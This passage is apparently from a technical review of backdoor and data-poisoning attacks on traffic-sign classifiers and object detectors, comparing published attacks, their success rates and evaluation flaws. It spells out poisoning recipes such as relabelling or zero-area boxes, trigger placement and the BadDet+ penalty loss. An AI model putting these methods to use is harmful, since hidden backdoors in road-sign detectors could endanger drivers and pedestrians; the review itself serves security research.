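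The paper describes its street-photograph test as a real-world attack. The target photographs came from the street, but the paper describes no test with a printed trigger. The trigger is a square at the bottom right that covers 4% of the image. If the square sits right in the corner of the crop, it falls on the background beside a round sign, where nobody could attach a sticker.

### What each attacker has to know

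The latent backdoor gives the attacker much more control over the result, but it requires a better guess about what the buyer will do.

| | Transfer attack (Gu and colleagues) | Latent backdoor (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the trigger in the student | More errors of all kinds | One chosen wrong label |
| System tested | Two-stage detector | Classifier for cropped signs |
| Trigger | Chosen freely | Computed for the target class |
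| Knowledge of the buyer's classes | None | One class that the student will include |
| Images from the buyer's task | None | At least one of the target class |
| Layers the buyer must leave alone | The convolutional layers | All layers up to the one where the attacker planted the trigger |

An attacker can easily guess a target class for traffic signs, since almost any US recogniser will include stop signs. The attacker can also influence which layers the buyer freezes by recommending a choice in the model's instructions. But a randomly chosen sticker is unlikely to work well as the trigger for a latent backdoor. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 random trigger patterns on signs, the attack's success rate stayed below 20%.

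Both attackers also need someone to download the model. Gu and colleagues found 22 model pages linked from the Caffe Model Zoo that had no checksum, a short code used to verify a downloaded file. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspect that the owner forgot to update the checksum, but a substituted model could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

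### When retraining breaks the backdoor

Retraining can remove a latent backdoor if it changes the layers that recognise the trigger. Yao and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer face recogniser with the trigger planted at layer 14. When retraining changed any earlier layer, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. But accuracy on ordinary faces also fell as they retrained more layers on the same data, so a developer with few images has a reason to leave the early layers frozen. Yao and colleagues didn't repeat this test on traffic signs.

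Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, confirmed the weakness on newer networks. After they retrained every layer of a backdoored ResNet-50 to classify aerial photographs into 45 types of scene, the latent backdoor had an ASR of 2.3%. Their ASR formula counts images that already belong to the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score about 2.2% if the classes were equally large.

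Their own attack reached 87.1% in the same test. The attacker simulates several retraining runs and computes a trigger that works after all of them, then trains the model on both the backdoor and a task like the buyer's. A final round of training suppresses the response to the trigger until the buyer retrains the model. Fixed patterns, including a sinusoidal one like the one Barni and colleagues used on signs, did much worse. So retraining the whole network is no longer a dependable way to remove a backdoor.

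The new attack still depends on the attacker predicting the buyer's task well. Jin and colleagues had the attacker prepare with one collection of aerial photographs and the buyer retrain on another, with "parking lot" as the target in both. The trigger made the retrained model classify 87.5% of images from other classes as parking lots when the pre-trained network was ResNet-50, 48.9% when it was CLIP and 39.7% when it was DINOv2. But when the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers and the buyer retrained on handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%, although the ten labels were the same. German and US speed-limit signs also share digits but differ in appearance, so these results don't settle whether a backdoor prepared with one country's signs would survive retraining on the other's.

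Jin and colleagues found that retraining can also erase this backdoor when the buyer's data includes clean, correctly labeled copies of most of the images the attacker poisoned. This could easily happen with traffic signs because so many developers and researchers use GTSRB.

A backdoor is harder to preserve when the buyer turns a classifier into a detector. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) that a backdoored classifier learns to respond to the trigger together with its background, because it classifies the whole image. A detector has to label a small region, so the response to the trigger alone may be too weak. They therefore trained the classifier on triggers with no background and with textures typical of the target class. They report that detectors built on the resulting network detected objects that weren't there. Their main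 tests used everyday objects, not traffic signs.

A search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found none that moved a backdoored detector from one country's signs to another's. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which retrained backdoored detectors of three newer designs on 100 clean images from the Mapillary sign dataset. After ordinary retraining, the median ASR was still 72%. Depending on the attack, success meant that the detector reported the attacker's class or missed the sign. In the misclassification attacks, the median true detection rate was 36%. The experiment tested repair and kept the same classes, so a buyer who retrained on thousands of frames with new classes might remove more of the backdoor.

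## What can a backdoored detector be made to do?

An attacker can train a detector to miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong class or draw its box in the wrong place. These errors are all possible because a detector outputs a list of any length, in which each entry has a class, a box and a confidence score. A backdoored classifier can only give the wrong class, because it outputs one class per image. A detector also processes the whole frame at once, so a trigger in one corner can change its output for a sign in another.

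Most of the evidence comes from two datasets of everyday photographs, COCO (about 118,000 training images and 80 classes) and the smaller PASCAL VOC (20 classes). COCO's classes include the stop sign but no other road sign. None of the experiments below used a traffic-sign dataset or singled out stop signs for attack.

### Four ways to poison one street scene

Suppose a 1,000×600-pixel training frame shows a stop sign on the left and a speed-limit sign on the right. The annotation file gives each sign's class and the top-left and bottom-right corners of its box. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four attacks. If the attacker wants to hide stop signs or make the detector report "give way", these attacks would change the frame as follows.

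| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Stop sign's entry | Speed-limit sign's entry | Added entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | "Stop", (200, 150) to (260, 210) | "Speed limit", (700, 180) to (740, 230) | None |
| Disappearance | Top-left corner of the stop sign's box | Deleted | Unchanged | None |
| Regional misclassification | Top-left corner of each sign's box | "Give way", same box | "Give way", same box | None |
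| Global misclassification | Top-left corner of the frame | "Give way", same box | "Give way", same box | None |
| Generation | A random spot, such as (450, 300) to (460, 310) | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Give way", (435, 285) to (475, 325) |

In the disappearance attack, the attacker leaves the stop sign in the picture but removes it from the annotation, so training penalises the detector for detecting it. In the generation attack, the attacker adds a false box of any chosen size to the annotation, centred on the trigger.

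The regional and global attacks change the annotation in the same way and differ only in where the trigger goes. The regional attack trains the detector to label a sign as give-way if the trigger is on it, while the global attack trains it to label every sign in the frame as give-way if a single trigger is present. However, in their regional tests Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every object outside the target class, so the results can't show whether a sticker on the stop sign would also change how the detector labels the speed-limit sign beside it.

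Signs that share a pole can also cause problems for the attacker. If their boxes overlap, a trigger on a stop sign may also lie inside a speed-limit sign's box, and the detector then trains on contradictory examples of the trigger's effect. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) solved this by also poisoning every box that overlaps a poisoned one, then every box that overlaps those, and so on.

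### BadDet's results

Chan and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but does not control training. They attacked Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector YOLOv3. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pattern, and the class to report or hide was "person". The poisoning rates below are shares of all training images.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
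|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

The success rates have different denominators. For generation, the rate is the share of triggers on which the detector drew a false box. For misclassification, it is the share of objects outside the target class that the detector relabeled. For disappearance, it is the share of people that the detector no longer reported. A box counts only if its confidence and IoU are both above 0.5. One of the two 75.7% figures for YOLOv3 may be a copying error, because the paper says the global attack always did worse than the regional one.

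Generation was the easiest attack. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to memorise the trigger, while a disappearance attack needs the trigger to cancel out the features of a real object. Adding the trigger made a detector without the backdoor miss fewer than 5% of the people, so the disappearances can't be explained by the trigger covering part of the object.

In the disappearance attack on VOC, the trigger cut the backdoored Faster R-CNN's average precision for people from 76.6% to 27.1%, but its mAP over all 20 classes fell only from 76.7% to 74.5%.

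Two of the findings suggest that road signs would be harder to attack than people. The regional attack did worse on COCO than on VOC, which Chan and colleagues attribute to COCO's many small objects, and signs are usually small. A disappearance attack can also poison 20% of the images only if at least 20% of them show the object. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep, they could poison only 1% of the images, and the success rate was 37.2%. A particular kind of sign probably appears in few street photographs, which would make it closer to sheep than to people. The other three attacks worked about as well with sheep as with people.

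The attacks also differ in how well they survive retraining. Chan and colleagues backdoored detectors on COCO, then retrained them on clean VOC images.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN after retraining | YOLOv3 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Disappearance | 63.0% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 13.9% | 14.5% |

Chan and colleagues think misclassification mostly failed because the two datasets define some classes differently. The trigger still made the detector label 38% of cars as people, but it did so for only 5% of televisions, and VOC's television class also includes computer monitors and laptops. A buyer who retrains a detector on another country's signs might similarly weaken a misclassification backdoor but barely affect one that makes the detector report signs that aren't there.

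### Boxes with no area

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, made objects of any class disappear. Their annotations give a box's centre, width and height, so the stop sign in the invented scene would start as

[230, 180, 60, 60, "stop"]

and the attacker would change it to

[230, 180, 0, 0, "stop"]

The poisoned entry stays in the file, but its box has no area and so no longer marks any part of the picture. Luo and colleagues argue that a person checking the data would not be suspicious, because annotators often overlook objects in crowded images. However, a program that searched for boxes with no area would find every poisoned entry, unless the attacker deleted the entries instead.

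Luo and colleagues used a white patch in the centre of the object as the trigger, one-tenth as wide and one-tenth as high as the object's bounding box. They poisoned 5% of COCO, compared with 20% in BadDet's disappearance attack. They report mAP on triggered images but not an attack success rate.

| Detector | mAP with trigger, no backdoor | mAP with trigger, backdoored | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
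| Faster R-CNN | 35.2% | 10.6% | 70% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 35.7% | 7.7% | 78% |
| TOOD (one-stage) | 39.2% | 13.5% | 66% |

On clean images, the backdoor cost each detector at most one point of mAP.

The attack had the least effect on small objects. For Faster R-CNN, average precision fell by 61% for small objects, 80% for medium ones and 67% for large ones, and the drop was also smallest for small objects in the other two detectors. A patch one-tenth as wide as a 30-pixel sign would be three pixels across, which may be too small for the detector to distinguish. One of the paper's example pictures shows a stop sign that the detector misses, but the paper doesn't report results for stop signs as a class.

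### Poisoned frames with correct annotations

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, used clean-label poisoning, so they changed only the pictures.

To make objects disappear, the attacker scatters copies of the trigger over the background of the training images. In the invented scene, the attacker might put five small patches of noise on the sky, the road and a wall, but none inside either sign's box. The detector learns that the trigger belongs to the background. When someone later puts the trigger on the stop sign, the detector treats that part of the frame as background.

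A generation attack is meant to make the detector report an object that isn't there. The attacker puts the trigger in the centre of every stop sign in the training images and leaves the "stop" labels unchanged. The detector learns to associate the trigger with stop signs and may then report a stop sign when the trigger appears on a bare wall.

Cheng and colleagues tested both attacks on COCO with four detectors, including DETR, which uses a transformer to predict all objects at once without first proposing regions.

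| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | ASR, disappearance | ASR, generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggers that made an object vanish or produced a false one. On detectors without a backdoor, the trigger made at most 6.6% of objects vanish and produced almost no false ones.

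In the disappearance attacks on Faster R-CNN and DETR, the attacker altered every training image, so the results are little evidence of what an outsider could do. Against YOLOv3, the attack's success rate was 92.6% when the attacker altered 5% of the images and 43.9% at 1%. If 5% were also enough for a street-sign dataset such as Mapillary's, the attacker would have to contribute about 2,600 of its 52,453 fully annotated photographs. The annotators would label the signs in those photographs correctly, but that would not stop the attack.

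The generation attack used every COCO training image that contains a hair dryer, about 190 images or 0.16% of the training set. The attack therefore suits rare signs, provided that the attacker can access nearly every training image of them.

The disappearance figures exclude small objects. Cheng and colleagues put the trigger only on objects at least five times as wide and as high, so that it wouldn't simply cover them. With a 30×30 trigger, the default in their follow-up tests, an object had to be at least 150 pixels wide and high. Few signs in a camera frame are that large. A 10×10 trigger also worked, with an ASR of 97.9% when the attacker poisoned every image, but this still limits the test to objects at least 50 pixels wide and high.

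Cheng and colleagues came closest to road conditions when they ran a COCO-trained detector on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The backdoored detector missed 97.5% of the objects that carried a trigger, and it reported a false object at 91.2% of the triggers placed in the background. They also planted both backdoors in one detector, with a different trigger pattern for each, and both still worked more than 90% of the time. An attacker could then choose at the roadside whether to hide a sign or make the detector report a false one.

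### Flooding and blinding the detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, assumed a stronger attacker, who controls the whole training run, and used that control to disable the detector for the entire frame. The annotations stay correct. The attacker instead adds a second loss, which applies only to images with the trigger:

L = α₁ L_attack(f(T(x)), y) + α₂ ℓ(f(x), y)

As before, T(x) is the image with the trigger and ℓ is the ordinary loss, but here y is the correct annotation in both terms. The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two aims, and the training software recalculates them during training.

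The attack loss has two versions. One, called *Sponge*, rewards the detector for treating as much of the frame as possible as objects. In the invented scene, the two real signs would be lost among many false detections. Detectors normally produce several overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates. Sponge makes the false boxes small so that they overlap less. More of them then remain after this step, and the detector takes longer to finish. The other version, *Blinding*, lowers the "object" score of every region and makes the detector unsure of every class, so it reports few objects or none.

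| Detector, on COCO | mAP with trigger, no backdoor | mAP, Sponge | mAP, Blinding | Time per frame, no backdoor | Time per frame, Sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 77 ms | 754 ms |
| YOLOv5 | 32.6% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5 ms | 114 ms |

The times are for a fast graphics card. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, so YOLOv5 could keep up before the attack but not during it. Faster R-CNN was too slow for such a camera even without the trigger.

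The trigger covered one sixty-fourth of the image. In the invented frame that would be 125×75 pixels, too large for a sticker on the 60×60 stop sign. But the trigger could be anywhere in the frame, so the attacker could use a separate object. Zhang and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector with computer-generated variations of a basketball, then tested it with a real ball filmed from 1 to 5 metres away. The attack worked in 75% of frames on average, but in only about 40% in the furthest of the five distance zones. A driver would usually want a sign recognised from much further away than 5 metres.

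### A mug anywhere in the frame

A detector may respond to a fixed trigger only where the trigger appeared during training, but an attacker can't control where in the camera frame an object will appear on the road. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an attack in which the attacker photographs a mug from several angles and pastes it into training images at random sizes and positions. For a global misclassification attack on the invented scene, the mug could appear on a wall between the signs, and the attacker would relabel both signs "give way".

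The paper tests only DETR and assumes the attacker has full control of training. It poisons 30% of the images for the misclassification attack and 70% for the disappearance attack. It compares the mug with an ordinary patch that was always in the top-left corner during training. The table gives the ASR with the trigger in that corner and the average ASR over a grid of positions across the image. The triggers are 50×50 pixels in a 640×640 image.

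| Attack | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, all positions | Mug, corner | Mug, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global misclassification | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Generation | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Disappearance of one class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The two triggers would have looked equally good if they had been tested only at the training position. The misclassification figures are also easier to achieve than BadDet's, because Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector changes the label of at least one object. In the invented scene, the attack would count as a success even if the speed-limit sign kept its correct label.

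The mug's size would be a problem at the roadside. A stop sign is roughly 75 centimetres wide and a mug about 10, so a mug next to the 60-pixel stop sign would be eight pixels wide. Liu and colleagues report results for mugs of 50 and 70 pixels. In a preliminary test, shrinking a fixed patch from its training width of 50 pixels to 10 cut the success rate from 87% to below 10%. Training with random sizes should help, but the published figures don't show whether it helps enough. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker could choose another object. A larger one would make more sense on a street.

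The paper reports using COCO, but its results may come from a smaller dataset such as VOC, which it used for preliminary tests. One pass through the training images took about 77 seconds on a single graphics card. With COCO's 118,000 training images, that would be more than 1,500 images a second, which is implausibly fast for this detector. The detector's clean mAP of 53.8% is also far above the 39.9% that Cheng and colleagues got with DETR on COCO.

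### Two ordinary objects as the trigger

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the relative position of two ordinary objects as its trigger, with no added pattern or special object. The attacker changes only the labels, so this could happen when a company trains its own detector on its own photographs but pays someone else to annotate them.

Their example is a person under an umbrella. The attacker writes the relation as conditions on the two boxes, where x runs from left to right and y from top to bottom:

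- y_min(umbrella) < y_min(person) < y_max(umbrella)
- x_min(umbrella) < x_min(person) < x_max(umbrella)
- x_min(umbrella) < x_max(person) < x_max(umbrella)

The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box extends past the person's on both sides. A program can find all such pairs from the annotations alone. In COCO, it found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images (1.5% of the training set). The attacker then changes each "person" label to "stop sign" or deletes it. The attacker can also change both labels, for example by renaming the person and deleting the umbrella.

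A version for road signs might use a speed-limit sign mounted directly below a stop sign. The attacker would relabel only frames in which the two signs share a pole, so the invented scene, where they are 440 pixels apart, would keep its original labels. Because the attacker can't add examples, the dataset must already contain enough suitable pairs. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack needs them in more than 0.9% of the images.

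They tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, both one-stage detectors, on nine videos of people with umbrellas, filmed in different light and from 1 to 17 metres away. They report success rates above 95% for single and combined attacks, including when the people and umbrellas moved in and out of the triggering position. The experiment used stop signs only as the false label. On a rainy day, a car with such a detector might brake for a falsely detected stop sign when a pedestrian carries an umbrella, even if no attacker is present.

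That also makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident. Correctly labelled test images from the same kind of streets would contain the trigger too. At COCO's rate of 1.5%, about 75 of 5,000 test images would show a person under an umbrella. The effect on mAP would be small, but anyone who looked through the errors could notice what they had in common.

### Does a proposal stage protect the detector?

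Experiments comparing one-stage and two-stage detectors have produced conflicting results about which are more vulnerable. In BadDet's disappearance attack, Faster R-CNN did worse than YOLOv3 by 12 points on VOC and almost 23 on COCO. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite, even though they poisoned ten times as many images for Faster R-CNN. With Shin's nearly invisible triggers, which require control of training, disappearance succeeded in more than 98% of cases on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Generation succeeded in 87% of cases on Faster R-CNN and 93% to 95% on the YOLO detectors. Faster R-CNN also needed a trigger twice as strong. Sponge reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy slightly more than YOLOv5's, but it slowed YOLOv5 by a factor of about 22, compared with 10 for Faster R-CNN.

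These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the proposal stage, because the detectors also differ in their feature extractors and training methods. The success rates are also in dispute, since *BadDet+* (2026) criticises how earlier papers measured them.

Cheng and colleagues show how a backdoor can exploit the proposal stage. They mapped the "object" scores that Faster R-CNN's region proposal network gave each part of an image, and the scores dropped sharply where a trigger lay on an object. The network discards regions with low scores, so if a cascade used this detector to find signs, even a clean classifier couldn't recover a missed sign.

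## Do the reported success rates for detector attacks hold up?

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from the researchers who designed the attacks, who measured success in different ways. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (January 2026) reran several of the attacks under the same rules and found many of them weaker than their reputation suggested. They also built a stronger attack, also called BadDet+, so they stood to benefit if the older ones did poorly.

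### One sign with two labels

A detector can report the same sign twice with different classes. The usual attack success rate (ASR) for misclassification counts a success whenever the detector reports the attacker's class, even if it also reports the correct one.

Suppose the stop sign in the invented street scene carries a trigger meant to make the detector label it "give way". The sign's true box is 60×60 pixels, and the detector reports two boxes.

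| Reported class | Confidence | Position compared with the true box | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0.91 | Three pixels to the right | 0.90 |
| Stop | 0.74 | Six pixels lower | 0.82 |

The box with the attacker's label and the box with the stop-sign label both pass the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Detectors commonly remove duplicates only within a class, so both boxes stay in the output. The attack counts as a success even though the detector also found the stop sign.

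To expose such cases, Dunnett and colleagues report a second measure, the true detection rate:

TDR = triggered objects still detected under their correct class / all triggered objects

The stop sign in the example gives an ASR of 100% and a TDR of 100%. If the detector had reported only "give way", the TDR would have been 0%. When the two rates add up to more than 100%, the excess is the minimum share of objects that received both labels.

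An attack can still succeed when the TDR is high. If the car's software keeps only the most confident label at each spot, it will act on "give way" here and the attack will succeed, but the attack will fail if the car stops whenever the detector reports a stop sign. TDR doesn't measure which label has the higher confidence, so it can't distinguish these outcomes.

Chan and colleagues checked for leftover correct labels when they introduced BadDet. They scored the detector's output on triggered images against the original labels, so a low mAP means that few correct labels remain. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 5.3% on triggered images and 36.1% on clean ones. On VOC, its mAP on triggered images was still 29.1%, although it had relabelled 88.2% of the objects. A class's average precision can't be much higher than the share of its objects that the detector labels correctly, so some VOC objects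 probably had both labels, perhaps with the correct one at low confidence.

### Other faults in the measurements

A detector's mAP can fall even if the detector still finds every object. Suppose it finds all ten stop signs in a test set but ranks two false boxes ahead of each true one. Precision is then one-third at every level of recall, so average precision drops from 100% to 33%.

Dunnett and colleagues found something similar in the attack by Luo and colleagues, which shrinks annotated boxes to zero area. The backdoored detectors often drew duplicate boxes and stray boxes beside the object. On triggered COCO images, the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell to 3.8%, but it still reported about 56% of the triggered objects under their correct class. DINO, a transformer-based detector (not the DINOv2 network mentioned earlier), had an mAP of 0.2% and reported only 2% of them. The mAP scores differ by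 only 3.6 percentage points, although only DINO had lost nearly all the objects. The comparison is slightly inexact because every object in an image carries a trigger in the mAP test, while apparently only one does at a time in the ASR test.

Trigger size also affects the success rate. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested their disappearance attack with triggers of one fixed size. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the test trigger to each object, the attack's ASR on Faster R-CNN fell from 61.8% to 38.2%. Training with triggers of random sizes gave an ASR of about 62% in both the fixed-size and scaled tests. A sticker on a road sign grows in the image as the car approaches, so the scaled test is closer to what an attacker would face.

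Chan and colleagues repeated their attacks with the trigger at a random place inside each object's box, during both training and testing, so Dunnett and colleagues overstate when they write that all earlier attacks were tested at only one trigger position. Misclassification succeeded in 88.3% of cases with random placement and 88.2% with the trigger in the corner, and disappearance succeeded in 67.8% and 67.3%. Chan and colleagues also counted vanished objects one by one, so the complaint about mAP applies more to Luo and colleagues' evaluation than to theirs.

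The remaining complaint is about what an attacker needs. In *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paste extra objects into empty parts of the training images. The attacker therefore needs a separate collection of objects to paste and scenes with enough free space, and a crowded street may not have that space.

The BadDet+ rules also have a gap, because they count an object as vanished if the detector no longer reports its original class. A stop sign that the detector relabels as "give way" would therefore count as a disappearance.

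Researchers still don't agree on what to count. For their umbrella trigger, Zhao and colleagues count successes by video frame and also report a *false trigger rate*, the share of frames without the triggering arrangement in which the attack happens anyway. A detector that misread every person would score 100% on both measures, and the high false trigger rate would show that the backdoor wasn't selective. Three months after *BadDet+*, Liu and colleagues counted successes by image. When the aim is to make the detector report false objects of any class, they count an image as a success if at least one box, anywhere in the image, doesn't sufficiently overlap any real object. An unpoisoned detector that makes an ordinary false detection in 20% of images would therefore score 20%.

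### The COCO results

Dunnett and colleagues tested three detectors on COCO: Faster R-CNN, DINO and the one-stage detector FCOS. The trigger was a blue square at the centre of the object, one-tenth as wide as the object's shorter side. They skipped objects that would have needed a trigger smaller than four pixels, so every object in the test was at least 40 pixels across. Many road signs in a camera frame are smaller than that.

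For misclassification, they compared BadDet, which needs only poisoned data, with BadDet+.

| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 97.27% | 1.54% |

BadDet and BadDet+ have equally good attack success rates (ASR) against Faster R-CNN, but they differ in how often they replace the correct label. BadDet+ replaced it on at least 96% of the objects. BadDet replaced it on only about 55% and left at least 44% with both the correct label and the attacker's.

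BadDet's ASR here is also far above the 62.8% that Chan and colleagues measured with Faster R-CNN on COCO. Excluding small objects probably explains much of the difference, since Chan and colleagues attributed their lower figure to COCO's small objects.

In the disappearance tests, the gap appears in the attack success rate (ASR) itself. The table gives the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer reported under their correct class.

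| Attack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Background triggers of one size, correct annotations | 38.2% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| Background triggers of random sizes, correct annotations | 61.9% | 55.2% | 79.9% |
| Boxes shrunk to zero area | 44.4% | 28.7% | 97.9% |
| Boxes deleted | 39.7% | 35.1% | 97.4% |

Deleting boxes is how BadDet hides objects of one class. Dunnett and colleagues extended the method to all classes.

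Some of these reruns are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Luo and colleagues described their attack as stealthy, but in the rerun, shrinking the boxes cut Faster R-CNN's clean mAP from 37.0% to 20.4%, a loss any buyer would notice. The rerun may therefore not have reproduced the attack well. Cheng and colleagues reported an ASR of more than 92% on COCO with 5% of images poisoned, while the rerun reached only 50.7% to 61.8%, even with fixed-size triggers. However, the COCO rerun included no YOLO detector, so the choice of detectors may explain part of that gap.

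BadDet+ also lowered clean mAP, by less than a point on Faster R-CNN but by almost six points on DINO, from 50.4% to 44.7% in the misclassification test.

### A penalty for the correct label

BadDet+ poisons the training images and annotations in the usual way, then adds a term to the loss that penalises the detector for recognising a triggered object correctly:

P = Σ −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

The sum covers every predicted box whose IoU with a triggered object exceeds a set limit. For each box, z is the raw score the detector gives the object's original class, and τ is the score above which the attacker considers the detector confident. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts the difference between z and τ to a number between 0 and 1.

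The penalty is 4.02 when z is 4 above τ, 0.69 when the two are equal, and 0.02 when z is 4 below τ. Training therefore puts strong downward pressure on a high score for the correct class and almost none on a score that is already low. Dunnett and colleagues call the term a *log-barrier* because it uses a logarithm and grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident in the correct class.

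The complete loss is

L = L_detection + λP

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty only pushes the correct label down. The ordinary detection loss, computed on the poisoned annotations, determines what replaces it. If the attacker relabelled the stop sign "give way", the score for "give way" rises. If the attacker deleted the annotation, the box becomes background and the sign disappears. One formula can therefore serve both attacks.

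Faster R-CNN needs a different version because it uses softmax, which converts the raw scores for all classes to probabilities that add up to 1. Only the differences between the scores matter. The network could lower every score by the same amount, escape the penalty on z and still report "stop" with unchanged confidence. To prevent this, the attacker replaces z with

s = z_y − log Σ_(c≠y) e^(z_c)

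Here y is the correct class and the sum covers all the other classes, including background. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for "stop", 2 for "give way" and 1 for "not a sign". Then s = 5 − log(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.69, and the probability of "stop" is 94%. Subtracting 3 from all three scores changes neither s nor the probability. The network can reduce s only by moving probability from "stop" to the other classes.

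Dunnett and colleagues also sketch a proof that the penalty leaves predictions on clean images almost unchanged. The proof assumes that the detector represents the trigger separately from ordinary objects, which is a large part of what needs to be proved. DINO loses accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the separation is imperfect in practice.

BadDet+ adds a penalty term to the victim's loss, so the attacker must control training and can't just supply images. This attacker is much stronger than one who poisons data, and closer to the dishonest contractor or the publisher of a pre-trained model. The extra work is small for such an attacker. Dunnett and colleagues started from normally trained detectors and continued training with half the images poisoned, and in the slowest case the penalty added about 12 minutes to each pass through COCO.

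### Mapillary signs and photographed triggers

Dunnett and colleagues used the Mapillary dataset for their traffic-sign tests and added YOLOv5 to the three detectors. They then ran the trained detectors on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), Doan and colleagues' photographs of real signs with physical triggers on them. They grouped the signs into Mapillary's broad categories instead of its 313 exact classes, so the results don't show whether an attacker could make a detector mistake one speed limit for another.

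In the *fixed* tests, the trigger was near the top of the sign, near the bottom, or in both places. The figures are averages over these three arrangements. In the *random* tests, the trigger could be anywhere in the sign's box. PTSD contains only the three fixed arrangements, so its column shows how detectors trained with random positions performed on these arrangements. Each cell gives ASR, then TDR.

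| Detector | Attack | Mapillary, fixed | Mapillary, random | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 95.7% / 85.7% | 94.0% / 97.9% | 97.8% / 99.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 97.8% / 4.1% | 97.0% / 9.1% | 85.8% / 28.8% |
| FCOS | BadDet | 93.3% / 34.5% | 84.9% / 67.0% | 73.5% / 84.3% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 96.4% / 6.8% | 93.1% / 17.0% | 80.6% / 39.7% |
| DINO | BadDet | 94.1% / 5.8% | 83.4% / 14.4% | 75.2% / 28.7% |
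| DINO | BadDet+ | 95.7% / 2.0% | 90.4% / 5.4% | 80.8% / 19.0% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 96.6% / 3.1% | 93.3% / 7.6% | 81.2% / 17.9% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 92.0% / 7.5% | 87.0% / 14.0% | 67.4% / 34.6% |

BadDet's attack on Faster R-CNN is the clearest case of adding a new label without removing the old one. The detector gave both labels to at least 97% of the signs in the PTSD photographs. The attack also lowered the detector's clean mAP on Mapillary from 55.3% to between 47% and 49%, while BadDet+ left it at about 54%.

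On YOLOv5, plain BadDet beat BadDet+ in every column, and on DINO it came fairly close. Dunnett and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is how detectors match predicted boxes to annotated objects during training. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several boxes to one object, so the pressure to drop the correct label is spread across them and some keep it. DINO matches only one box. They say YOLO does too, but YOLOv5 normally matches several, so their second explanation probably matters more for that detector. YOLOv5's loss penalises even a modest score for any class other than the annotated one, which includes "stop" once the attacker has relabelled a stop sign.

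The disappearance results differ even more between detectors. Each cell gives the ASR for fixed trigger positions in training, then for random ones.

| Detector and test set | BadDet+ | Boxes shrunk to zero area | Boxes deleted | MORPHING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Mapillary | 94.9% / 89.4% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 4.2% / 3.9% | 12.9% / 4.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, PTSD | 62.0% / 63.2% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 7.7% / 2.6% |
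| FCOS, Mapillary | 93.8% / 83.7% | 61.9% / 32.8% | 59.0% / 27.5% | 13.2% / 7.4% |
| FCOS, PTSD | 59.6% / 62.3% | 15.4% / 13.3% | 14.5% / 14.7% | 15.2% / 12.5% |
| DINO, Mapillary | 97.8% / 92.3% | 28.0% / 8.1% | 94.4% / 87.2% | 64.3% / 57.4% |
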